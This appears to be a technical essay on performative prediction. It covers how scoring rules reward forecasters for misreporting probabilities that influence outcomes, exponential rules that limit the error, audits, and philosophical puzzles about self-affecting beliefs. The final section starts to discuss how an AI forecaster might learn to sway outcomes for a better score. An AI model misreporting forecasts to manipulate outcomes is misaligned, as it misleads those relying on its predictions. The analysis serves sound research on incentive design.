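According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), the first work on performative prediction had already shown that the best-scoring answer and the self-consistent one can differ for machine-learning models in general. But that work took the loss function as given. Oesterheld and colleagues let the principal choose any strictly proper scoring rule and found that none of them solves the problem in every world.

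Boeken and colleagues later proved a related impossibility result using a different argument. They consider cases where any nearly correct forecast leads people to take an action with hard-to-predict results, while a false forecast leads them to take one with easy-to-predict results. The false forecast can then score higher.

### How often the two coincide

Proposition 1 shows that bad worlds exist, and Theorem 2 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that, under certain assumptions, they are not rare. Suppose that the response function is random and always smooth, and that its height and slope at any point have a bounded joint density, so that neither has a positive probability of taking one exact value. Then, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and score-maximising. The result holds for any strictly proper rule that is smooth enough, and for any number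 of outcomes.

This follows from the condition derived above. The self-consistent answer and the best-scoring report coincide only if the graph of f crosses the diagonal exactly where the stake is zero, or is exactly level where it crosses. A randomly drawn smooth curve generally does neither, just as a randomly drawn line generally misses a particular dot.

The theorem excludes reports of exactly 0 and 1. If a forecast of certain success would make success certain, that forecast is self-consistent and has a loss of zero, so no other report can score better.

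Second, the theorem's assumptions exclude some realistic cases. One is a forecast that has no influence, whose response function is level everywhere. Another is a forecast whose readers ignore small differences. If donors treat every forecast between 65% and 75% alike, the graph of f is level across that range, and the website gains nothing by moving its forecast from 70% to 73%. It might still gain by jumping to 90%, but if no such jump helps, the honest forecast scores best. People often read probabilities this coarsely, so exact agreement may be less rare in practice than the theorem suggests.

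Third, the theorem does not establish how large the difference is. A report of 0.7001 in place of 0.7 would satisfy it, though that difference is too small to matter to readers.

### How large the difference can be

Oesterheld and colleagues measure the difference in two ways. The first is the report's inaccuracy, |p − f(p)|, its distance from the true probability once the report is made, which matters to anyone relying on the forecast. The second is the report's distance from the self-consistent forecast, |p − p*|, which shows how far the forecaster has moved from the honest answer. In the appeal example, the inaccuracy is 0.075 and the distance from the honest answer is 0.1.

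Theorem 3 limits the inaccuracy. When there are two outcomes, it says that a score-maximising report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| · |g(p)| / g′(p).

The limit is therefore the local strength of influence multiplied by the forecaster's stake and divided by g′(p), which measures how sharply the rule penalises a wrong report. For a report strictly between 0 and 1, this follows from the condition for the best report. That condition can fail for a report of 0 or 1, but a score-maximising forecaster still cannot gain by moving its report towards the true probability, which is enough to prove the inequality.

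The version for many outcomes has the same structure:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ · ‖g(p)‖ / γₚ.

Here p and f(p) are lists of probabilities, and double bars around a list mean its Euclidean length. ‖Df(p)‖ is the largest factor by which a small change in the report can be magnified in the true probabilities, and γₚ is the smallest curvature of G at p.

Theorem 4 limits the distance from the self-consistent forecast when the strength of influence L is below 1. The report can be no further from p* than its inaccuracy plus the distance from f(p) to p*. Since p* = f(p*), that second distance is at most L|p − p*|. Rearranging gives

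|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L),

and we can then apply Theorem 3 to the right-hand side. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this parallels an earlier bound for machine-learning models, while their bound on inaccuracy has no direct counterpart there.

For the Brier rule, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, so the inaccuracy is at most L|p − 0.5|, which never exceeds L/2. For the logarithmic rule, it is at most L·p(1 − p)·|ln(p/(1 − p))|. Oesterheld and colleagues find numerically that this bound is largest at a report of about 0.82. They give the maximum as 0.316L, measured as a Euclidean distance between pairs of probabilities, which corresponds to about 0.224L for the probability of the event itself. The worst case under the logarithmic rule is therefore a little less than half that under the Brier rule.

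The next table applies both rules to the charity appeal, with p* = 0.7 and α = 0.25.

| Rule | Best report | True probability after it | Inaccuracy | Limit for this report | Limit for any report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Logarithmic | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.056 |

Under the Brier rule, the limit on this report's inaccuracy is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075, which equals its actual inaccuracy. Theorem 4 limits its distance from 0.7 to 0.075/0.75 = 0.1, which equals the actual distance. In a linear world the strength of influence is the same everywhere, so the inequalities become equalities as long as the best report is strictly between 0 and 1.

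The logarithmic rule does better here, but its advantage is less clear for rare events. Suppose a forecaster predicts the probability of a currency crisis, and a reassuring forecast calms investors. Let p* be 1% and α again be 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is about 0.35%, which makes the true probability about 0.84%. The report is off by only half a percentage point, but it understates the danger by a factor of more than two. Oesterheld and colleagues find the same pattern when they measure inaccuracy in log odds, a scale on which the difference between 1% and 0.1% is large.

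The Brier rule is even worse in this case. Its best-scoring report is 0%, even though the true probability would then be 0.75%. A 0% report can't score best under the logarithmic rule, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

The limit on the distance from p* becomes useless as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no better general limit exists. In one response function of the kind their proof uses, the true probability is 0.024 + 0.97p if the report p is at most 0.8, and 0.8 if the report is higher. The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. But a report of 0% lowers the true probability to 2.4% and has an expected loss of only 0.024. This report is off by just 2.4 percentage points, though it is 80 points from the only honest answer. So a principal who restricted a forecaster to questions with a single, desirable self-consistent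 answer could still get a very different outcome.

### What simulations add

To see how large the differences typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters scored by the Brier rule. They began with two outcomes and linear response functions, varying α from 0 to 1 and p* across its whole range. For each combination, they calculated the best-scoring report and compared it with the true probability and with p*.

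For α up to 0.5, they found that some choice of p* produced an inaccuracy equal to the theoretical limit. With α = 0.25, this happens when p* is about 0.83. The best report is then 1, the true probability is 0.875, and the inaccuracy is 0.125. When α is above 0.5, the largest inaccuracy falls again, for the same reason as in the table for the charity appeal. They found the same pattern with the logarithmic rule. They also note that weak influence can still produce fairly large inaccuracies for some values of p*.

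Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so they then simulated questions with five outcomes. For each simulated world, they drew five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome. Each was the true distribution if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 1. After any other report, the true distribution was an average of the five, weighted by the reported probabilities. They generated 1,000 worlds and dropped 52 because the search for the best report took more than two minutes, which left 948.

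| Euclidean distance from the best report to… | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true distribution that follows it | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| the self-consistent forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives a Euclidean distance of 0.1, and moving about 11 points gives 0.152. Differences of this size would matter for many decisions. The means are well above the medians because a minority of worlds produced much larger differences.

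The strength of influence was a poor predictor of how inaccurate the best-scoring report would be, with a correlation of only about 0.31. The best-scoring report also tended to be more inaccurate when the self-consistent forecast was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this correlation was somewhat stronger, at 0.41. This fits the theory, since a forecaster has a larger stake in the outcome when its report is more lopsided.

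The theoretical limits were also much looser with five outcomes. The limit based on the strength of influence alone exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.40 on average, four times the average inaccuracy. The limit that also takes the report into account exceeded the actual inaccuracy by only 0.064. But the principal can calculate this second limit only after the forecaster reports, and only if she knows how strong the influence is.

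These averages depend heavily on how Oesterheld and colleagues generated the worlds. Their trend lines imply an average strength of influence of about 0.56, so a change in the forecast could typically shift the true probabilities by more than half as much. That may be realistic for a central bank's inflation forecast, but it is far too high for most forecasts about the economy or the weather. We therefore can't infer from the simulations how inaccurate real forecasts would be, and Oesterheld and colleagues present them only as an initial estimate from a toy model.

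Assuming a linear response is also limiting, because a linear response has the same slope everywhere and, apart from special cases, only one self-consistent forecast. It cannot represent readers who react only when a forecast crosses some threshold, or a panic that starts suddenly. Nonlinear responses like these could reduce the incentive to misreport, as when donors ignore small differences, or make it much larger, as in the example where the best-scoring report was 80 points from the honest one.

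The simulated forecasters also know exactly how the world will respond. Uncertainty about this does not remove the incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster can average over the possibilities. If the website thinks α is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, its best report is the same as if it were sure α was 0.25. But a forecaster would find it hard to discover the benefit of exaggeration from its own results. When influence is weak, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of α. In the charity example, exaggeration lowers the expected loss by 0.005 when α is 0.25, but by only about 0.0001 when α is 0.05. Even with α at 0.25, the website would need about 17,000 forecasts of each kind before the difference in average loss was likely to be twice its standard error.

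## Designing a scoring rule to limit the error

For two outcomes, a score-maximising forecaster's inaccuracy is at most L|g(p)|/g′(p), where L is the strength of influence, |g(p)| is the forecaster's stake, and g′(p) is the sharpness of the penalty for a wrong report. The principal can't change L, but she chooses the scoring rule. If some rule kept |g(p)|/g′(p) small at every p, its best-scoring reports would all be nearly self-consistent.

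To limit the error more than the Brier rule does, a scoring rule has to penalise errors most sharply where the stake is largest. Doubling every payment doesn't help, because it doubles both the stake and the penalty. Raising the penalty evenly doesn't help either. If g′ is at least γ everywhere, then g rises by at least γ between p = 0 and p = 1, so the largest stake is at least γ/2. The Brier rule already achieves this minimum, with g′ = 2 and a largest stake of 1.

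### The exponential rule

Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential function. For a single probability, their rule amounts to

G(p) = e^(Kp)/K,

where K is a number the principal chooses. The stake is then g(p) = e^(Kp), and g′(p) = Ke^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K at every report. The inaccuracy is therefore at most L/K, and a principal who wants it to be at most ε can set K = L/ε. The forecaster receives e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't.

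This proves their Theorem 5, that for two outcomes and a known limit on the strength of influence, some proper rule makes the error as small as the principal likes. If L is below 1, setting K to the larger value L/((1 − L)ε) also keeps the report within ε of the only self-consistent forecast.

In the earlier charity appeal example, the self-consistent forecast is 0.7 and the strength of influence is 0.25. Setting K = 25 limits the error to one percentage point. The best report is then about 0.713, which makes the true probability about 0.703. Under the Brier rule, the best report was 0.8 and the error was 7.5 percentage points.

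*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on which Oesterheld and colleagues based their paper, gives an analogy that helps explain why this works. A proper scoring rule is equivalent to a market in which the forecaster can buy securities that each pay $1 if the event happens. The price rises as the forecaster buys, and the forecaster's report is the price at which it stops buying. Its stake g(p) is the number of securities it holds then, and g′(p) is the number on offer around that price. If buying more makes the event more likely, the forecaster may overpay for a few extra securities because this raises the value of all those it already has. The post compares this to a crypto trader who buys his own NFTs at high prices to create hype.

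Overpaying for a security is attractive when the forecaster already holds a lot of it and has to buy only a little more. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster that has reported 0.7 holds 0.4 of a security and needs to buy only another 0.02, or 5% of its holding, to raise its report by one percentage point. Under the exponential rule with K = 25, it must buy another 28% of its holding for each extra percentage point, all at too high a price.

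### What the precision costs

With K = 25, holdings grow by 28% with every percentage point, so the penalty for overstating the probability by a given amount is about 270,000 times as large when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. If the principal sets the penalty for an overstatement at one cent when the true probability is 25%, an overstatement of the same size costs the forecaster about $2,700 when the true probability is 75%.

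A symmetric version of the rule is much less extreme. Let

G(p) = (e^(K(p − 0.5)) + e^(−K(p − 0.5)))/K.

The ratio of stake to penalty still never exceeds 1/K, so the guarantee is the same, but the penalties now grow from 50% towards both 0% and 100%, instead of from 0% to 100%. The table compares the two versions for a strength of influence of 0.25. The last two columns show the ratio of the highest to the lowest penalty for a small misreport, for true probabilities between 25% and 75%.

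| Limit on the error | K | Exponential rule | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 2 points | 12.5 | 520 | 11 |
| 1 point | 25 | 270,000 | 260 |
| 0.5 points | 50 | 72 billion | 130,000 |

For comparison, the logarithmic rule limits the error to 5.6 points at this strength of influence, and its penalties vary by a factor of only 1.3 over the same range. So a principal could lower the limit from 5.6 points to 2 with tolerable drawbacks. Lowering it to half a point looks hopeless with either version.

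Could some other rule avoid the cost? Theorem 6 says that none can avoid it entirely. Suppose a proper rule keeps the error below ε for every response function with strength of influence at most L. Consider the cost of overstating the probability by 4ε/(L + 1), for true probabilities between p₁ and p₂ (the theorem excludes a narrow band near 0 and 1). The highest such cost is at least

L/(2L + 6) × (3(L + 1)/(L + 3))^((L + 1)(p₂ − p₁)/(8ε) − 5/2)

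times the lowest. The number raised to the power is above 1 whenever L is positive, and ε is in the denominator of the exponent, so the ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The proof considers worlds where a higher forecast makes the event less likely. In these worlds, a forecaster with a positive stake gains by reporting too low a probability. To prevent this, the stake must grow by at least a fixed percentage over every short interval of probabilities, so it grows at least exponentially. For L = 0.25, that percentage is about 15, and the interval is 3.2ε long.

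The theorem is less informative at ordinary levels of precision. For L = 0.25 and true probabilities between 25% and 75%, its formula gives a ratio of about 1,900 when the permitted error is 0.1 percentage points, but a number below 1, which is uninformative, when the permitted error is one point. A rule with a far lower ratio than the symmetric one may therefore exist when an error of one point is allowed.

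Oesterheld and colleagues call it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars near a probability of 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2. Nobody would work hard on the low-paying questions. If the principal scales all the payments down to fit a budget, the small ones shrink further.

Training a neural network with such a rule raises a similar problem. Training adjusts the network a little after each outcome, and the average adjustment caused by a wrong report is proportional to g′(p). With K = 25, the exponential rule would correct an error at 75% about 270,000 times as strongly as the same error at 25%. A network uses the same parameters for many questions, so training would sacrifice accuracy in its other forecasts to improve the high ones. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the network might predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3.

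The exponential rule also does not remove the incentive to choose among self-consistent forecasts. G rises with p under this rule, so the forecaster prefers the highest one. In the bank-run example, if the principal sets K to limit the error to one point, the forecaster publishes about 91%, and the true probability of a run is about half a point lower. This forecast is far more accurate than the 100% it would publish under the Brier rule, but the bank still probably fails. Replacing p with 1 − p in the rule would lead the forecaster to publish just under 10%. As with the bonuses for one outcome, the principal has to know which outcome is better before choosing the rule.

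### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, a forecaster can gain by misreporting the relative chances of two of them to shift the chance of the third. Suppose candidates A, B and C are standing for election, and the self-consistent forecast gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. If the published forecast shows B ahead of C, more of A's supporters vote because they see B as a threat. For every ten points of B's forecast lead over C, A's chance rises by one point, and B's and C's each fall by half a point.

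The Brier loss for three candidates is the sum of the squared gaps between each candidate's forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. The honest report has an expected loss of 0.56. The report with the lowest expected loss, about 0.557, gives A 60.8%, B 23.7% and C 15.5%. The true chances after this report are 60.8%, 19.6% and 19.6%. The forecast for A is correct, but the forecaster has made A's victory more predictable by reporting a false difference between B and C.

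To deter this, a rule would have to penalise errors about B and C heavily compared with the forecaster's stake in A. The exponential rule could make the penalty grow with the stake because there was only one direction in which to misreport. Here the misreport is about B and C while the stake is in A, so the penalty can't track the stake in the same way.

We can see the obstacle by drawing G as a surface above the triangle of possible forecasts, with contour lines joining forecasts that have the same honest expected score. The stake points straight uphill, across the contours. For a small misreport along a contour, the ratio of the penalty to the stake depends only on how sharply the contour bends. Making the surface exponentially steeper leaves the contours where they were and multiplies the stake and this penalty by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

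The principal would therefore need contours that bend sharply everywhere, but such contours don't exist. Oesterheld and colleagues draw a circle in the middle of the triangle and take the point on it where G is highest. The contour through that point encloses the circle, so it bends no more sharply there than the circle does. They then construct a response function under which a sideways misreport near this point moves the true probabilities uphill, and show that the forecaster gains from it.

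Their Theorem 7 states that, for three outcomes and any strength of influence, no proper rule can guarantee an error below some positive minimum. When L is small, the proof shows that this minimum is at least about 0.013L, measured as a Euclidean distance. For L = 0.25, that amounts to moving about a quarter of a percentage point from one outcome to another, which hardly matters in practice, but the true minimum may be much higher. The Brier rule's error with three outcomes is at most about 0.82L. So when influence is weak, no proper rule can improve on the Brier rule by more than a constant factor, though the proof only shows that this factor is at most 64.

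A principal cannot avoid the theorem by asking one forecaster three yes-or-no questions, one for each candidate, and scoring each answer with the exponential rule, because the sum of the three scores is itself a proper rule for three outcomes. Boeken and colleagues show that asking for forecasts conditional on how people respond does not fix the standard proper rules either.

### Paying for the probability without influence

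In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan counts a report as honest only if it equals p₀, the probability the event would have without the forecast's influence. He treats any other report as manipulation, even if it turns out to be accurate.

The two standards agree under the drift model, where the probability moves part of the way from p₀ to the report, because a report of p₀ leaves the probability at p₀ and is therefore self-consistent. Under the reversion model, where confident forecasts make the event less certain, they disagree unless p₀ is 0.5. In the election with p₀ = 0.9, the self-consistent forecast was 0.78. The exponential rule could bring the forecaster's report close to 0.78, but Chan would call that a misreport.

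Chan proves that strictly proper rules fail his standard in both models, unless p₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1. (He assumes that the rule treats the event and its absence alike, which the exponential rule doesn't.) The reason is visible in the slope of the expected score,

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

Under drift, the first term is zero at p = p₀, but the second is αg(p₀). This is positive when p₀ is above 0.5, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating. Under reversion with p₀ above 0.5, both terms are negative. After a report of p₀, the true probability is lower than p₀, so a lower report would be more accurate. A lower report also keeps more of the favourite's supporters voting, which raises the probability of the outcome that gives the forecaster a higher score.

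The table shows three possible reports in the election with p₀ = 0.9.

| Report | True probability after it | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, the probability without influence | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 0.78, the self-consistent forecast | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.70, the best-scoring report | 0.83 | 0.16 |

The best-scoring report is dishonest by either standard. But most of the incentive to report something other than 0.90 is an incentive to be accurate about the election that will take place, so it seems odd to call it a flaw in the scoring rule.

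Chan also calculated the best reports numerically under the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule and the spherical rule, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the Euclidean length of the whole forecast. Under reversion, the Brier and spherical rules kept reports closer to p₀ than the logarithmic rule did. Under drift, no one rule kept them closest for every p₀. He concludes that a principal who lacks an accurate model of the influence will find it hard to pick the best rule.

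His remedy is to stop paying for accuracy. The forecaster receives a fixed fee k and faces an audit that is more likely to catch a misreport the further the report is from p₀. With an expected fine of c(p − p₀)², the expected payment is

k − c(p − p₀)²,

which is highest at p = p₀ whatever the response function. In the charity example, no fine on top of the Brier rule removed the exaggeration entirely. With a fixed fee there is nothing to gain by exaggerating, so any positive c is enough.

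The audit relies on knowing p₀, but a principal who already knows p₀ does not need a forecaster. Chan acknowledges that without this knowledge, a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one.

An auditor could use a rough estimate of p₀, as long as it is right on average. Suppose she fines the forecaster in proportion to the squared distance between the forecast and her estimate. The expected fine is then c(p − p₀)² plus a constant for the noise in her estimate, so the forecaster still does best to report p₀. She could also save money by checking only a few forecasts, chosen at random. But she needs a source of unbiased estimates. The outcome would normally be one, since a variable that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has an average of q, which is why the Brier rule works for the weather. After a performative forecast, however, the average outcome is f(p), not p₀.

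Alternatively, the auditor could check whether the forecaster reported what it believed. For example, Chan suggests that a court could demand documents from a financial institution suspected of misreporting an economic figure. The auditor then doesn't need to know p₀, but the forecaster has no reason to find it out, since an ignorant forecaster who sincerely reports 0.5 passes the audit and collects the fee. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proposed a "skill-free" rule, under which an honest forecaster would expect the same score at every probability, and raised the same difficulty by asking where the forecaster's skill would then come from. The commenter thought that giving the system separate modes for observing the world and answering questions could solve the problem.

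## Beliefs that change their own truth

So far, a forecaster could believe one thing and report another. Philosophers have studied a version of the problem where this difference doesn't arise, because they use scoring rules to grade beliefs themselves. According to accuracy-first epistemology, credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) are better the closer they are to the truth, and a rule such as the Brier loss measures how far away they are.

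The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes how philosophers use the theory of rational choice to establish norms of belief. One such argument concludes that credences should obey the laws of probability because, if they don't, some other credences are more accurate whatever happens. Like McCarthy's theory of payments, these arguments usually assume that the facts do not depend on what the person believes. Hilary Greaves dropped this assumption in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (*Mind*, 2013).

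### Leap and Promotion

In Greaves's Leap case, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence in success is x, his chance of success is also x. Every credence is therefore self-consistent, and the expected Brier loss is just the unpredictability, x(1 − x).

In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers modest employees, and she can't hide her confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Her expected loss is

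(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x² = 1 − 3x + 3x².

| Credence x | Expected loss in Leap | Expected loss in Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

In Leap, credences of 0 and 1 score best, even though Bob is sure to fall if his credence is 0 and sure to get across if it is 1. Greaves was unsure what to say about him. An extreme credence is certain to match the outcome perfectly, but any other credence still matches his chance of success, which is normally all we ask of a credence.

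In Promotion, 0.5 is both the only self-consistent credence and the one with the lowest expected loss, but this depends on the symmetry of the example. Suppose a more generous boss promotes Alice with probability 0.9 − 0.5x. The self-consistent credence is then 0.6, but, as with the charity appeal, it does not have the lowest expected loss. A credence of 0.575 has a slightly lower expected loss, although Alice would then be less confident than she knows her chances justify.

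### Evidence and causes

Decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate an option that is correlated with the facts. Evidential decision theory asks how likely each outcome is given that the person takes the option. Causal decision theory asks how likely each outcome would be if she were to take it. Greaves applied both theories to the choice of a credence. For a single event E, evidential epistemic decision theory recommends the credence x that minimises

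P(E | x)(1 − x)² + (1 − P(E | x))x²,

where P(E | x) is the probability of E given that the person adopts x. The causal version replaces P(E | x) with the probability that E would have if she adopted x.

In Leap and Promotion these probabilities are the same, because the credence itself changes the chances. Both theories therefore recommend the score-maximising credence, which is 0 or 1 for Bob and 0.5 for Alice.

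The evidential and causal theories disagree when a credence is only a symptom of something else. Suppose Carol is ill and her optimism has no effect on her health, but a gene makes people both more optimistic and more likely to recover. Among patients whose credence in recovery is x, a fraction x recover. Under the evidential theory, Carol's best credence is 0 or 1, as it is for Bob. Under the causal theory, becoming more optimistic can't change whether she has the gene. If she currently thinks her probability of recovery is 0.7, her best credence under this theory is 0.7, because the Brier loss is strictly proper.

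However, the current probability may change while Carol makes up her mind. If she notices that she is about to settle on 0.9, she has evidence that she has the gene. The deliberational version of the causal theory takes this into account by having her revise her credence until she reaches one that still looks best once she expects to adopt it. In a case like hers, this happens only when P(E | x) = x, meaning that the credence is self-consistent. Every credence is self-consistent for Carol, so she could stop anywhere.

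If the gene instead made optimists less likely to recover, so that a fraction 1 − x recovered, her credence could settle only at 0.5. Starting from 0.9, she would realise that her probability of recovery was 0.1. If she moved a tenth of the way towards the new probability each time, her credence would fall to 0.82, then to about 0.76, and continue towards 0.5.

Deliberation doesn't make intermediate credences acceptable in Leap itself. Whichever of them Bob expects to adopt, he knows that adopting 0 or 1 instead would make his credence match the outcome more closely.

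### Bribing a believer

Greaves concluded that a variant of the causal theory handles most of her cases well, but she found some where no theory seemed to give the intuitively right answer. In the best known of these, Imps, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2.

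Suppose Emily believes what she sees, so x = 1. Each of the ten children then has a probability of one half of coming out, and her best credence for each is 0.5. If she can instead convince herself that there is no child in front of her, she is completely wrong about that child, but the other ten are certain to come out and she can be certain that they will.

If she matches her other credences to the chances, her total expected Brier loss is

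(1 − x)² + 10(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

This loss is 2.5 for the honest credence, x = 1, and 1 for the false one, x = 0. With n children in the summerhouse, the honest credence has a loss of n/4, and the false one still has a loss of 1. To minimize her loss, Emily should therefore choose x = 1 if there are three children in the summerhouse and x = 0 if there are five.

Changing the accuracy measure doesn't remove the problem. The logarithmic rule would keep Emily's best credence that there is a child in front of her above 0, but with ten children it would still be only about 0.06. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, note that for any measure of accuracy one can construct a case in which taking the bribe increases overall accuracy.

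Most people think Emily would be irrational to take the bribe. She has conclusive evidence that the child is there, and what the others will do has no bearing on whether it is. The *Counterfactualism Handout* reports that many philosophers prefer norms such as believing what is in fact likely on one's evidence, and worry about any norm that would license such bribes. Selim Berker, who raised related objections in 2013, wrote of "the separateness of propositions", echoing a familiar complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons when it lets benefits to some people make up for harm to another. On this view, being right about other propositions likewise doesn't make up for an error about one.

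Emily would also be in an odd position after taking the bribe. Konek and Levinstein point out that she would know of a more accurate set of credences than her own, namely certainty that all eleven children are outside. But if she tried to adopt it, the ten would become less likely to come out, and she would end up less accurate than before.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that the examples in which Greaves's characters knowingly adopt false beliefs involve several propositions. Their results, discussed earlier, show that this can happen with a single proposition, as in the generous version of Promotion.

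### What accuracy is supposed to measure

One reply is that accuracy arguments were never meant to tell people which beliefs to bring about. James Joyce, whose 1998 paper launched the modern accuracy arguments for the laws of probability, defends them along these lines in a 2018 chapter, "Accuracy, Ratification, and the Scope of Epistemic Consequentialism". On this view, an accuracy score assesses credences as estimates of the facts, and is not a reward that a believer should try to increase by changing those facts. A credence passes the relevant test, ratification, if it still looks best on the supposition that one holds it. Suppose Bob's credence that he will succeed is 0.7, which makes his chance of success 0.7. With that chance held fixed, no other credence has a lower expected loss, so he has no reason to think his own mistaken.

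This reply requires a sharp distinction between assessing beliefs and choosing them. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) also argue that epistemic decision theory has conflated two projects, but they reject Propriety, at least for epistemic decision theory as they think it should be understood. Propriety is roughly the norm that rational people expect their own credences to be the most accurate, and many results in the field depend on it. *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism* says that technical achievements have sometimes obscured the philosophical issues here, though it credits Joyce with seeing some need for categorical distinctions.

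Konek and Levinstein give a detailed account of where the line falls and why, starting from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If butter is on his list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Desires are like the shopping list because we act to make the world fit them, while beliefs are like the detective's record because they should fit the world.

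Konek and Levinstein evaluate the act of adopting a credence differently from the state of having it. The act is good if it causes good results, and if Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is the best act. The state is good if it fits the world as it is, including any effects the credence has already had. They give the example of a God who believes there is light when there isn't. That belief is inaccurate, and its power to bring about light does not make up for this.

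They count a person as epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she should prefer some other credal state to her own. To apply the test, we fix the chances that her credences produce and find the credences with the lowest expected loss under those chances. Because the Brier loss is strictly proper, those credences always equal the chances. A person therefore passes only if her own credences equal the chances they produce. Bob passes with any credence, Alice only with 0.5, and Emily only if she is certain of the child in front of her and has a credence of 0.5 for each of the others.

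Konek and Levinstein consider whether to take the bribe a practical question, even if Emily wants only accuracy. They compare her to a person whose evidence shows that their partner is cheating, but who would be better off believing otherwise. Reading a sister's diary might also make someone's beliefs more accurate, but nobody thinks that leaving it unread is epistemically irrational.

One objection is that if accuracy is what makes beliefs good, a rational person should want more of it. Konek and Levinstein accept that Emily may be certain that other credences would have been more accurate. They reply with an analogy. If you want your partner to receive a gift she wants, you could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The gift would match her desire very well, but in the wrong way. This seems right about gifts, but it concedes something to the critics. If only accuracy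 reached in the right way counts, then a policy can't be judged solely by how much accuracy it produces.

The test also needs an extra rule if Emily is to fail it. Once she has taken the bribe, she is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out. Her expected loss, calculated from those credences, is zero, so she seems to be doing perfectly. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy from the chances she knows, even where her own credences differ from them. They admit that this rule is not fully general, because it would give the wrong answer in a case constructed to reward her for having false credences about the chances themselves.

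### When no belief is stable

Michael Caie's objection, in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), concerns a proposition P that is true exactly when a person's credence in P is below 0.5. P is about her credence, so the credence determines whether P is true without causing anything.

If her credence in P is 0.5 or more, P is false, and otherwise it is true. Suppose we score her credences in both P and its negation. The laws of probability require them to add up to 1, and her lowest possible total Brier loss within those laws is 0.5, with a credence of 0.5 in each. Credences of 0.5 in P and 1 in its negation add up to 1.5, but they make P false and give her a loss of only 0.25. If we judge credences by the accuracy that results from having them, we must recommend breaking the laws that accuracy arguments were supposed to justify. This is a more serious problem for the accuracy-first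 programme than Imps, where Emily could take the bribe and still obey the laws of probability.

Holding the facts fixed avoids this recommendation but leaves her with no acceptable credence. If she knows her own credence in P, she can work out whether P is true. With a credence of 0.5 she should be certain that P is false, but a credence of 0 would make it true. The same difficulty arose in the Covid-19 example, where the response function jumped over the diagonal.

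Konek and Levinstein discuss a version of Promotion in which the boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise. They accept that she is irrational whatever she believes, and argue that the requirements of practical rationality can also be impossible to meet. Suppose two buttons pay money, and a machine reads Betsy's preferences and always puts more money behind a button she doesn't prefer, so that whatever she prefers, she should prefer something else. They attribute this problem to the world rather than to their theory.

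That is a fair defence against the charge of inconsistency, but Alice still has to believe something. A credence of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 and a credence of 1 is wrong by 1, but both fail the test, which does not rank one as worse than the other.

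## How an AI forecaster could come to influence outcomes for a better score

In the examples so far, the forecaster tries to maximise its score by assumption. Developers can't assume this about an AI system they train. They choose the scoring rule and training method, and then have to find out what the system does. In the bank-run example, a report of 100% has the best expected Brier score, but a system trained on the Brier loss wouldn't necessarily give that report.

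Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call it "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if not. When a forecast influences its outcome, the incentive to misuse that influence is nearly always present, as Oesterheld and colleagues proved for smooth response functions, but whether it is revealed depends on the training.

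### Why past data does not reward influence

Developers usually train forecasting systems on events whose outcomes they already know. Suppose a system learns from records of past bank runs. For each record it produces a probability, which the training algorithm compares with what happened. The bank failed or survived years ago, so no report can change the outcome. The response function is therefore constant for every example, and the system does best by reporting the true probability.

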